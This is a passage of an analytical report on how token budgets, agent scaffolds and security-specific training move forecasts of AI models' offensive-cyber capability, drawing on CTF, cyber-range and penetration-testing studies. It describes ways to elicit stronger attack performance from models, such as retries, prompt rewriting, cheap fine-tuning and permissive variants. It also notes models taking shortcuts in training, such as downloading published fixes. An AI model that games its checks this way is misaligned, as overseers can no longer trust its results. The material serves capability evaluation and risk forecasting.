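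Missing data could make the fitted exponent too low. A long task has a recorded minimum token count only if some model solved it within the cap, so the tasks that need the most tokens are absent. One result, from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, is closer to the higher figure. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens there on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

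The cost of a week-long task depends heavily on which of the two token figures is used. If AISI's most expensive run used all 50 million tokens, it cost at most $1.20 per million. At that rate, each attempt at a week-long task would cost about $60 to $70 with 50 to 60 million tokens, and $1,200 with a billion. Even $1,200 is well below a security expert's weekly pay, but hundreds of attempts at that price would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

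*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the extra tokens that larger tasks need from the gains that come from using more tokens on the same task. It is normal for a larger task to use more tokens, just as a longer job takes a person more hours. The returns are worse when a model needs more and more tokens to succeed at a task it would otherwise fail. For tasks that are easy to check, the post offers the guess that an eightfold increase in compute might double the time horizon. The security experiments show better returns than that.

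### Lyptus's rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex

Lyptus raised the budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million tokens, and its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. The horizon grew 3.4-fold, or by 1.76 doublings. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress:

$$5.7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

The larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short online summary of the study, describes the test as a rerun of the model's failures. If Lyptus kept the original successes and repeated only the failed tasks, the score could rise but not fall, and some of the retries would have succeeded even at the old budget.

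The logistic curve gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that all tasks of the same length are equally hard and that attempts are independent. A model with success rate p then solves a task at least once in two attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

This reaches 50% when p is 29%, so the new horizon is the task length at which a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time. The steepness of the curve, β, determines how much longer the new horizon is than the old one.

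| Steepness β | Gain from a second attempt alone | In months | Left for the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4-fold | 7 | 3 months |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 4 | 6 months |

The assumption that all tasks are equally hard probably exaggerates the effect of a second attempt. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others at 2 million tokens, a second attempt at that budget adds nothing, and all 10 months come from the larger budget. The larger budget could therefore account for anywhere from about 3 to 10 months. Lyptus could settle the question by rerunning the failed tasks at 2 million tokens, or by running every task once at 10 million.

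### One-time gain or faster progress?

AISI's newer analysis avoids the problem of second attempts because it calculates horizons at both budgets from the same runs. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, AISI estimates an increase from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months. But the same analysis finds faster progress over the past year, even under the small cap of 2.5 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days under that cap. At that pace, models under the small cap would need 6 to 8 months to reach the horizon the best models now have under the large cap.

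The 14-hour figure is fragile because it is longer than any task in AISI's suite. The newer analysis uses a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so produces an estimate even when a model hardly ever fails, but that estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, whereas only a one-time gain would have left the doubling time unchanged. The Decoder gives the doubling time at that budget as 40 to 50 days. At that rate, reaching 16 times the present horizon would take about 6 months, compared with about 10 under the small cap.

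The true difference in pace between the two budgets is probably smaller than 60%. At one doubling every 79 days, the middle of the range for the small cap, the horizon doubles 4.6 times in a year. A trend 60% steeper adds another 2.8 doublings, which is the entire present gap between the two budgets. These figures imply that the extra tokens made no difference a year earlier, but the March study found that older models also gained from larger budgets.

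The gap also cannot keep widening forever if the power law holds. Once only tokens limit a model at both budgets, a 20-fold larger budget lets it complete tasks 20 times as long when α is 1, or about 70 times as long when α is 0.7. The gap is now sevenfold. If it kept growing by 2.8 doublings a year, it would reach those limits in roughly 6 to 14 months, after which the trends at the two budgets would have the same doubling time.

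Other work also suggests diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off after some number of tokens in every release period it examined. It also found that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks, which fits AISI's steeper trend. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) draws returns to spending as flattening sooner for AI agents than for humans, and considers this accurate for most tasks today.

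The best interpretation is that a larger budget gives a one-time gain, and that progress also speeds up temporarily because newer models use the larger budget better. The evidence for the one-time gain is much stronger. A reasonable estimate is that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens gives a gain equal to 6 to 13 months of progress on self-contained security tasks. Another 20-fold increase would require a billion tokens per attempt, so testers cannot cheaply repeat the gain every year. If a threshold caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens, neither effect will make models reach it sooner.

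## Experiments that vary tools, agent programs and prompts

Testers can give a model more time in the same agent program by raising its token budget, or they can change the program itself. In 2024, changing the program raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved on one security benchmark from half to nearly all. By 2026, a model often scores about the same in two well-made programs, although there are exceptions, especially on long, open-ended work.

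### What the parts are for

The agent program usually runs a model's commands through a command line. Attempts can fail there for trivial reasons, such as the model writing a command in a format the program can't read or calling a tool that isn't installed. Requiring a fixed output format and installing the usual security tools prevent many of these failures. Some programs also turn the model's description of the next step into specific commands. One example is Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic.

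A planning step makes the model write out an approach before it acts, so that it doesn't spend the whole attempt on its first idea. But plans can backfire. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, didn't identify its solution as poor until the last step, and submitted it anyway.

During long attempts, models lose track of early findings and give too much weight to recent ones. Memory aids help with this. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes an early example, PentestGPT, a 2023 program that keeps a branching to-do list.

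Splitting the work among several agents also helps with memory, because each agent needs to read only the text for its own part. In one system that Happe reviews, planning by a lead agent improved results sixfold, and specialised agents doubled them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER, which uses three agents, solved 19.0% of a set of university CTF challenges, while the earlier program EnIGMA solved 13.5%.

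A checker catches false successes, such as a guessed flag. On a CTF, the checker can be a few lines of code. Where no such test exists, a second model can judge the first one's work. In METR's program Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose the next action, and several more rate the proposals before the program carries out the highest-rated one.

### Palisade's plain agents

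InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level CTFs. Its original program gave a model ten turns per task, showed it only its last five actions and cut each output to 500 characters. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o in this program after removing 15 tasks that were unsolvable in their set-up. The model solved 26 of the remaining 85 tasks with one attempt at each, and 43 with ten.

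The researchers, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, then spent about five weeks improving the program. They gave the model its full history, longer outputs, up to 30 turns and the tools it had tried to use. They also used a method called ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought before each command, and added a planning step by the stronger model o1-preview. This version solved 81 of the 85 tasks within five attempts. When GPT-4o did its own planning, it solved 79.

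The best comparison is between the 43 tasks solved with the old program and the 79 solved with the new one, because both results used only GPT-4o and it had fewer attempts with the new program. The 81 solved tasks would beat the previous best result, EnIGMA's 72 out of 100, even if all 15 omitted tasks counted as failures.

No single part that the researchers tested explains most of the gain. The final version solved 8 fewer tasks without the fixed output format, 4 fewer when the limit was cut from 30 turns to 10, and 3 fewer when either the planning step or the extra software was removed. The researchers considered ReAct the most important improvement but did not remove it in this test. A method that explored several branches of actions and kept the most promising did no better than the simpler agent.

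Memorised answers may have inflated the scores. The agent occasionally submitted a flag that belonged to a different task. When the researchers told it to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got 9 right, although 7 of those tasks seemed easy. Memorisation would help the model in both programs, so it probably affects the two scores more than the difference between them.

### An open contest

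Palisade next invited outsiders to build better agent programs. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside human teams for $7,500 in prizes. The first had 20 tasks that agents could solve on their own machine. The second had 62 tasks, about two thirds of which required connecting to an external machine.

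| Agent | Work on the program | First contest (20 tasks) | Second contest (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code with a CTF prompt | Existing coding agent | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's ReAct agent with planning | Built for InterCode-CTF | 14 | 2 |

The contest did not require a particular model, so it compares whole systems. Palisade set the difficulty of the first event so that its own agent would solve about half the tasks. That agent solved 14, and four of the other six agents solved 19. The 500 hours of work on CAI gave it no visible advantage there, but the tasks were too easy for one to show.

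CAI did much better than the others in the second event, but a limitation of Palisade's set-up may explain most of its lead over Claude Code. The set-up was not designed to interact with external machines, so Palisade's agents could reasonably attempt only about 21 of the 62 tasks. Claude Code solved 5 tasks, or 24% of those 21, while CAI solved 32% of all 62. If CAI did about equally well on tasks with and without external machines, it led Claude Code by only about 8 percentage points on the tasks both could attempt.

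### Five improvements for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with very little computing power. They set a limit of 8 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. That much computing time would cost less than $36. They tested five changes using an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and allowed no help from stronger models or outside knowledge.

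| Change | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, from 1 to 10 | InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF, Cybench | Higher scores, with diminishing returns |
| More turns, from 10 to 30 | InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF, Cybench | Higher scores, with diminishing returns |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | InterCode-CTF | Largest gain, better than simply trying again |
| Training the model on 33 of its own successful runs | InterCode-CTF | Higher scores on new tasks |
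| Having the model redesign the agent's workflow | InterCode-CTF | Higher single-attempt scores, but erratic progress |

On 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF, the unmodified agent succeeded 58% of the time. Wei and colleagues report that an attacker can raise this rate by more than 40% within the budget, which would be at least 81%. But the 58% is for a single attempt, while the improved score allows several. A second attempt alone could raise 58% to as much as 82%, so much of the reported gain may come from retries. Prompt rewriting did better than plain retries, which is stronger evidence that a smarter program helps.

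Prompt rewriting works well with repeated attempts, because each failure provides information for writing the next prompt. A little training also worked well with repeated attempts. After five passes through the 33 runs, the trained model beat the original at every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, its answers became less varied and its scores over many attempts fell.

Other combinations are limited because their methods share the eight-hour budget. It allows 33 attempts of 20 turns but only 5 of 50 turns, and training or workflow redesign leaves time for at most three repeats. An attacker whose target locks accounts after failed logins may get only one attempt, which rules out both retries and prompt rewriting. For that case the researchers measured single-attempt scores, which stopped improving once the agent had 40 turns.

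### Simple set-ups with newer models

In 2026, a standard coding agent with simple prompts was enough to solve a whole set of CTFs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND ran Claude Code with two public models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no real security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process stopped responding. The models solved every task in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20.

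RAND had earlier given the same tasks to people who used August 2025 models as chatbots. Even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder tasks in the eight hours they had. Better models cannot explain all of the difference, because the set-up changed too. A person who uses a chatbot does the work of an agent program, running commands and deciding what to report back, and may do it badly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that poor prompts and missing context often limited results at a live event more than the model's reasoning did. RAND could separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up by running an August 2025 model in Claude Code.

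Palisade had already found that a simple set-up could do well in difficult competitions. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live events with newly written tasks. They either used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or pasted each task into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's hardest events, 49th of 474 in another and 43rd of 518 in the third. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution and corrected it after the researchers showed it the error message, so they did a small part of the agent program's job by hand.

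Neither study rules out gains from a better agent program. RAND's models solved everything, which left no room for improvement, and Palisade did not test GPT-5 in a more elaborate program at the same events.

### Different programs with the same recent model

METR compared agent programs on its software tasks by measuring the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct program, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Claude Code and Codex had no significant advantage. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help to a nonexistent user, which suggests that a program designed for conversation is not ideal for an unattended test.

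Security tasks show larger differences, at least with a weaker model. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran five agent programs with the same model on 33 Cybench tasks. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, two simpler programs solved 10, and CAI solved 7. CAI issued about 12 commands per task, while Codex issued about 104. CAI had been the best AI entrant in both of Palisade's contests, and most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the company that makes it.

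The researchers also ran four of the programs in parallel. Together, the programs solved 19 tasks when they shared findings and 17 when they did not, a difference that could easily be luck. The total of 17 also reflects four attempts at each task, so a fair test of whether using different programs helps would give the best single program four attempts too.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because a frontier model would solve the easier tasks with any agent program, which would shrink the differences between programs. They expect these differences to fade as a benchmark approaches saturation. This is different from fading as models improve, because the same frontier model might again depend heavily on its program on a harder benchmark.

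Two studies support this possibility. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three agent programs on general assistant tasks, using five recent models. One of the predictions it published in advance was that stronger models would depend less on the program, but the results contradicted this. Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from structured programs on the harder tasks than the weaker Claude models did, and its scores varied by up to 28 points between programs. Models from Google and OpenAI did not show the same benefit from a team of agents.

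The other study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), used a penetration test, in which testers look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems with its permission. It ran GPT-5 in several programs, including Codex and a new one called ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor directs up to eight agents at once. ARTEMIS clearly did best, while the others strayed from the overall goal and did only superficial work. In some of the other programs, models also refused work that they accepted in ARTEMIS, so part of the difference may come from refusals rather than skill.

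A model may get the same average score with two agent programs but solve different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two programs on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The choice of program can therefore change when a model first solves a particular range, even if it doesn't change the average score.

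### The gain in months

The table converts each gain in logits into months of ordinary progress, using the method described earlier for thresholds stated as percentages. For the 2024 case it uses AISI's older doubling time of 8 months, and for the 2026 security cases it uses AISI's later one of 4.7 months. The steepness of the success curve, β, is unknown for these benchmarks, so the ranges run from β = 2 to β = 1.

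| Case | Change of program | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, 2024 | Original program to Palisade's | 15 to 29 months |
| Mid-level model on Cybench, 2026 | Worst of five programs to the best | 4 to 8 months |
| Mid-level model on Cybench, 2026 | Best single program to four that share findings | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on software tasks, 2026 | METR's programs to the companies' coding agents | About zero |

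Palisade's data allow a rough check on the first row. In the original program, the best single-attempt score rose 10 points over fifteen months of new models, from 47% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 57% with o1-preview in September 2024. The better program added 42 points for GPT-4o. But the original program hid most of a model's own work from it, which would also hide much of the progress between models, so this comparison probably overstates the new program's effect relative to that of better models.

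The drop from over a year to almost nothing also exaggerates how much the value of agent programs has declined, because Palisade started from a very restrictive program, whereas METR compared programs that were already good. A fair test would put a 2026 model into the original InterCode-CTF program, with its ten turns and shortened outputs, and the model would probably do much worse there too. The gain from improving a current standard program has clearly shrunk on self-contained tasks, where 0 to 3 months is a reasonable estimate of it. That estimate does not apply to long operations on real networks, where ARTEMIS still made a clear difference.

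### When later models absorb the gain

Training can make parts of an agent program unnecessary. ReAct prompted models to reason before each action, which reasoning models now do without a special prompt. Some early agent programs supplied background documents on security, but Happe reports that newer models can attack a test network without them.

Anthropic describes tests of six models, with and without the Incalmo toolkit, on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model completed an attack on any network without the toolkit, but with it, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes a later update in which Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can succeed on a minority of the networks with only a command line and standard tools.

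The Incalmo study first appeared in early 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 came out that September, so on most of these networks the toolkit gave an advantage equal to more than half a year of model progress. The advantage would probably be smaller elsewhere, because the toolkit's developers built some of the tools specifically for these scenarios.

Training cannot replace everything an agent program provides. No matter how capable a model is, it cannot attack an external machine if its program has no way to connect to one. Removing such a restriction produces a lasting gain, but only once.

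When models absorb the gain from an agent program, the program brings forward near thresholds more than distant ones. In the earlier invented example, the fourfold gain lets models reach a near threshold 12 months sooner. If models have absorbed half of that gain by the time they approach a later threshold, the program lets them reach it only 6 months sooner.

Absorption can also make a trend look faster than it is. Suppose the horizon with the best available program doubles every 6 months, and that program is initially worth two doublings over a plain one. If models gradually learn to do without it over two years, the horizon with the plain program rises by six doublings instead of four, so its measured doubling time is 4 months. The doubling time returns to 6 months once nothing is left to absorb. AISI measures its trend with a simple program, so its doubling time may already include some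 of this catching up. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates that trend and then moves the predicted date a year earlier to account for better programs would count part of the gain twice.

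## Experiments that train models on security tasks

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it further after pretraining, either by having it practise security tasks or by teaching it from records of successful attempts. OpenAI tried this on one of its open models in 2025 and gained almost nothing, while academic researchers who started from weaker models raised their scores by about ten points. In 2026, OpenAI began training its commercial models to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported a large jump in security skill that it attributed to general training.

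### Practice that a program can grade

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. This requires an easy and reliable way to tell success from failure. Security tasks often have one, because a program can check whether a flag is correct or whether an input crashes the target.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi's language-model team, describes training two models to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the same kind of task as in CyberGym. A large program may have dozens of ways to crash, so a check for any crash can reward a model for triggering the wrong flaw. CyberGym's comparison with the repaired program can reject a correct answer if the repair is incomplete, and a language model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi accepts an input only if it causes the right type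 of error in the right part of the code, which a program can check by comparing text.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that a flag does not show how the model obtained it, so training may reinforce a shortcut even when the check on the outcome is perfect. On programming tasks, Xiaomi found that models downloaded the published fix instead of working one out. The team used a separate agent to search the training environments for such shortcuts, blocked the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more.

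### The supply of useful tasks

Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts at each task. If all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, the team discarded the task, because there was no difference between the attempts to learn from. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that a task is useful is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 81% for a task the model solves in one of every 10 attempts, 15% for one in 100, and 1.6% for one in 1,000. It is also 15% for a task the model solves 99% of the time. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks as the model improves. The leading models of 2026 solve nearly every task in the older CTF sets, so they can learn very little from those sets.

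Old CTFs are also hard to collect in working order. Organisers usually shut down their servers after a competition, and rebuilding one challenge can take an expert up to an hour. Cyber ranges take much longer. AISI worked on one, Zero Energy, for five months. Vulnerability reproduction tasks are easier to collect, because OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that CyberGym draws on, has tens of thousands of confirmed flaws. But a model that practises only on these tasks doesn't learn to move through a network or choose its own targets.

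Long tasks also provide little feedback per attempt. Attempts in Xiaomi's training averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and a pass-or-fail check gives each attempt only one reward. On a 32-step range, an attempt that fails at the last step would earn the same reward as one that fails at the first. *Mastermind* (2026) addresses this by rewarding intermediate milestones on CyberGym. It trains the choice of strategy and leaves the model that carries it out unchanged.

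A model given extra rewards may learn to collect them without finishing the task. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains a small model to gain full control of a Linux machine, therefore keeps verified success as the main reward and tests each extra reward separately.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle for a large company. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for its smaller one, including training in programming, office work and visual design.

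### OpenAI's training of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make it with further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

The researchers trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from high-school competitions, university competitions and an uncategorised set. The model had a terminal with security tools and a web browser, but they blocked websites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a separate set of professional-level CTFs for the final test.

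The score on the professional CTFs rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. It remained below that of o3, an older OpenAI model without this extra training. On five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs, and having it propose several actions at each step and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

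Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred more tasks made little difference, since gpt-oss had already received extensive training as an agent. They also acknowledged that their training set was small, with many cryptography puzzles and no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software.

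The result probably still holds for similar training on the stronger models of 2026, because 264 fairly easy CTFs barely helped gpt-oss and would be even less help to a model that already solves them. The result is much weaker evidence about training on tens of thousands of harder tasks.

The zero scores on the ranges are even less informative, because a model whose success rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would almost certainly still score zero in a normal test. A model that never completes a range also gets no reward to learn from, unless the developer rewards partial progress. AISI found that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, so reinforcement learning on ranges would now have successes to reinforce. Security training could therefore help more in 2026 than in 2025.

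### CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero

Academic studies have mostly used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate records of successful attempts. Working environments are in short supply, so *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated them. It used 6,188 public write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a CTF. One language model played the competitor, while a second, which could see the write-up, played the computer and made up plausible outputs. This produced 9,464 training records.

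The same group built real environments for its next study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote the set-up files for 658 archived CTFs, taking half a second each on average. About 98% of the environments passed automated checks in all three trials. Two open models solved 274 of the challenges, sometimes with a write-up as a hint, and the researchers kept at most two records of successful attempts per challenge, 486 in all.

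Both studies trained the open model Qwen3-32B and tested it on 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, a university-level set and Cybench.

| Qwen3-32B | All 323 tasks | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 22.0% | 5.0% |
| After CTF-Dojo, 486 real records | 31.9% | 17.5% |
| After Cyber-Zero, 9,464 simulated records | 33.4% | 17.5% |

The large gain on Cybench is a rise from only 2 solved tasks to 7. The smaller Qwen3-14B solved 5 without any training, which suggests that the larger model's starting score was unusually low. The result for all 323 tasks is more reliable. The gain equals about 3 to 7 months of progress at AISI's older doubling time of 8 months, which suits models of that period better.

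Zhuo and colleagues report that scores rose almost linearly with the number of CTF-Dojo records, but this trend cannot continue for long. Cyber-Zero used 19 times as many records and scored only 1.5 points higher. Either CTF-Dojo's records from real environments are much more useful than Cyber-Zero's simulated ones, or the returns from adding records diminish quickly.

The researchers took reasonable precautions against overlap between training and test tasks. Cyber-Zero excluded every competition that appears in the three benchmarks, and CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that the benchmarks also contain. CTF-Dojo also deleted the hints from its records and checked a fifth of the records by hand for traces of them. Qwen3's original training data may still have included solutions to the test tasks, but these would also have helped the model before its training on security tasks.

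### Why weaker models gained more

Training on successful runs raised Qwen3-32B's score by about ten points but gpt-oss's by no more than four, probably because much of the gain came from learning to work as an agent, which gpt-oss could already do.

Cyber-Zero provides some support for this. Zhuo and colleagues also trained two models that other researchers had specialised for software engineering. The smaller one solved none of the 323 tasks before training on the simulated records and 16.7% afterwards. It is more plausible that this model could not at first use the new agent program than that it knew nothing about security.

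Before security training, the larger of these software models scored 12.7%, while the general coding model it was made from scored 23.2%. Narrow training on programming can therefore lower security scores, at least when the test uses an unfamiliar agent program. Xiaomi varied the agent programs during training to avoid dependence on a particular one.

The academic gains also brought weaker models to a level that other models had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, which produced many of the CTF-Dojo records, scored 30.3% on the same tasks, close to the 31.9% scored by the model trained on those records. Imitating stronger models is an inexpensive way to catch up, but it is less clear that it can advance the frontier, where no stronger model exists to imitate.

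Xiaomi trained much larger models with reinforcement learning and reports that scores on its own security benchmark rose during training. Scores on programming, office and visual tasks rose in the same run, and Xiaomi's larger model went from 58.4 to 72.6 on one programming benchmark. Some of the security gain may have come from practice on these other tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of training on security tasks.

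### The dispute over the jumps of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they say emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

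Outsiders cannot verify the explanation, and the word "explicitly" is open to interpretation. Training a model to fix crashes in large programs also teaches it much of what it needs to cause them. Anthropic could count such tasks as ordinary programming, while another developer might call them security training.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that general improvements in the company's models carry over to specialised fields such as security. Seven weeks later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented the first model OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

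According to OpenAI's figures for the two models, GPT-5.3-Codex did not improve more on security than on other tasks. It should have if that training had a strong effect of its own.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (ordinary computer use) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 1.09 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 0.65 |
| CTFs | 67.4% | 77.6% | 0.52 |
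| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 0.32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real programming problems) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.02 |

The CTF gain is in the middle of the range. It equals about 2 to 3.5 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, and the models came out a little over a month and a half apart. Direct training therefore put GPT-5.3-Codex at most about two months ahead of the trend on CTFs, and possibly not ahead at all. The training may have helped more with finding flaws in real code, which OpenAI trained the model to do and which CTFs test only partly.

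The timing also favours general training as the explanation. Scores on OpenAI's internal CTFs rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, before the company had directly trained any model to identify vulnerabilities. This gain was about 2.1 logits, four times the later one. However, OpenAI's wording leaves open the possibility that the earlier models were trained on other security tasks, and the gpt-oss study shows that the company already had a training set of CTFs by summer 2025.

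The best evidence that a developer can control security skill separately from general capability comes from Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing certain security capabilities during training, and that the model's score on a document-reasoning benchmark rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was about as skilled at security as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own tests, even though it was more capable overall.

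Opus 4.6 was about two months old by then. If security skill stayed the same over that time, Opus 4.7 fell about two months behind the trend. But Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction to show that the reduction caused the lag.

For GPT-6 Astra, neither explanation has much support. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model a significant step up in security skill and the first to reach the company's Critical level, but does not attribute the improvement to any particular kind of training.

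On present evidence, general training explains most of the recent gains better than training on security tasks does. This conclusion depends heavily on statements from companies that don't publish their training data, and general training now includes so much programming that the two explanations partly overlap.

### Models trained to refuse less

Some commercial models with "Cyber" in their names differ from the standard version mainly in how often they refuse requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be permissive about security work. It is available to vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that it is less likely than the standard model to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI followed it in May with a limited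 preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Fewer refusals can raise a score without any gain in skill. Suppose a model refuses 20% of tasks and solves 80% of the rest, for a score of 64%. If training removes the refusals and the model does equally well on the extra tasks, it scores 80%. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that increase looks like 3 to 5 months of progress. If the tester had switched off refusals from the start, the model would have scored 80% both before and after training.

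In the gpt-oss study, training the model not to refuse accounted for part of the improvement in biology. It had no such effect in security because the original model never refused the test tasks. A permissive variant therefore reaches a threshold sooner only if the original model refuses some of the test tasks.

### What each explanation implies for dates

Suppose the horizon doubles every 5 months and a target is four doublings, or 20 months, away. The effect of a change in security training depends on how much of the growth comes from that training. The shares of growth below are invented.

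| Share of growth from security training | If all developers stop it | If its contribution doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 40 months | 13 months |

If security skill mostly follows general training, developers can delay reaching a threshold by only a couple of months unless they also slow their work on programming and reasoning. If training on security tasks causes half of the growth in skill, their decisions about that training could delay the date by 20 months or bring it forward by 7.

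The table is based on the assumption that security training changes the rate of progress, but the training may instead give a one-time gain. The cases above suggest that this gain equals 0 to 2 months of progress for leading models on self-contained tasks. No public study has measured it for long attacks on networks, where it could be larger.

A single company has less influence than the table suggests, because a rival close behind may continue the training. Outsiders can also train open-weight models on security tasks. Xiaomi has published training environments and software that make reinforcement learning easier to reproduce.

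A controlled comparison could settle how much security training contributes. A developer would take one model before reinforcement learning and train two copies with the same amount of compute, one on a mixture that includes security tasks and the other with ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty in their place. The developer would then test both on new security tasks and ranges, with the same agent program and token budget and with refusals switched off. If the security training doubled the horizon, it would be worth about 5 months of progress.

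Xiaomi could run this experiment with its smaller model for about $1.8 million, judging by the cost of its earlier run. It would have to repeat the comparison with the larger model to find out whether the gain grows with general capability.

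## Results of new models on simulated networks and real software

Developers rarely publish controlled experiments on their training, so most evidence about progress in 2026 comes from testers who give each new model tasks that its predecessors failed. AISI did this on three simulated networks, and Irregular did it on staged attacks and real software. Scores rose quickly, but faults in some of the tests make the dates when models reached thresholds less certain than they appeared in headlines.

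### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

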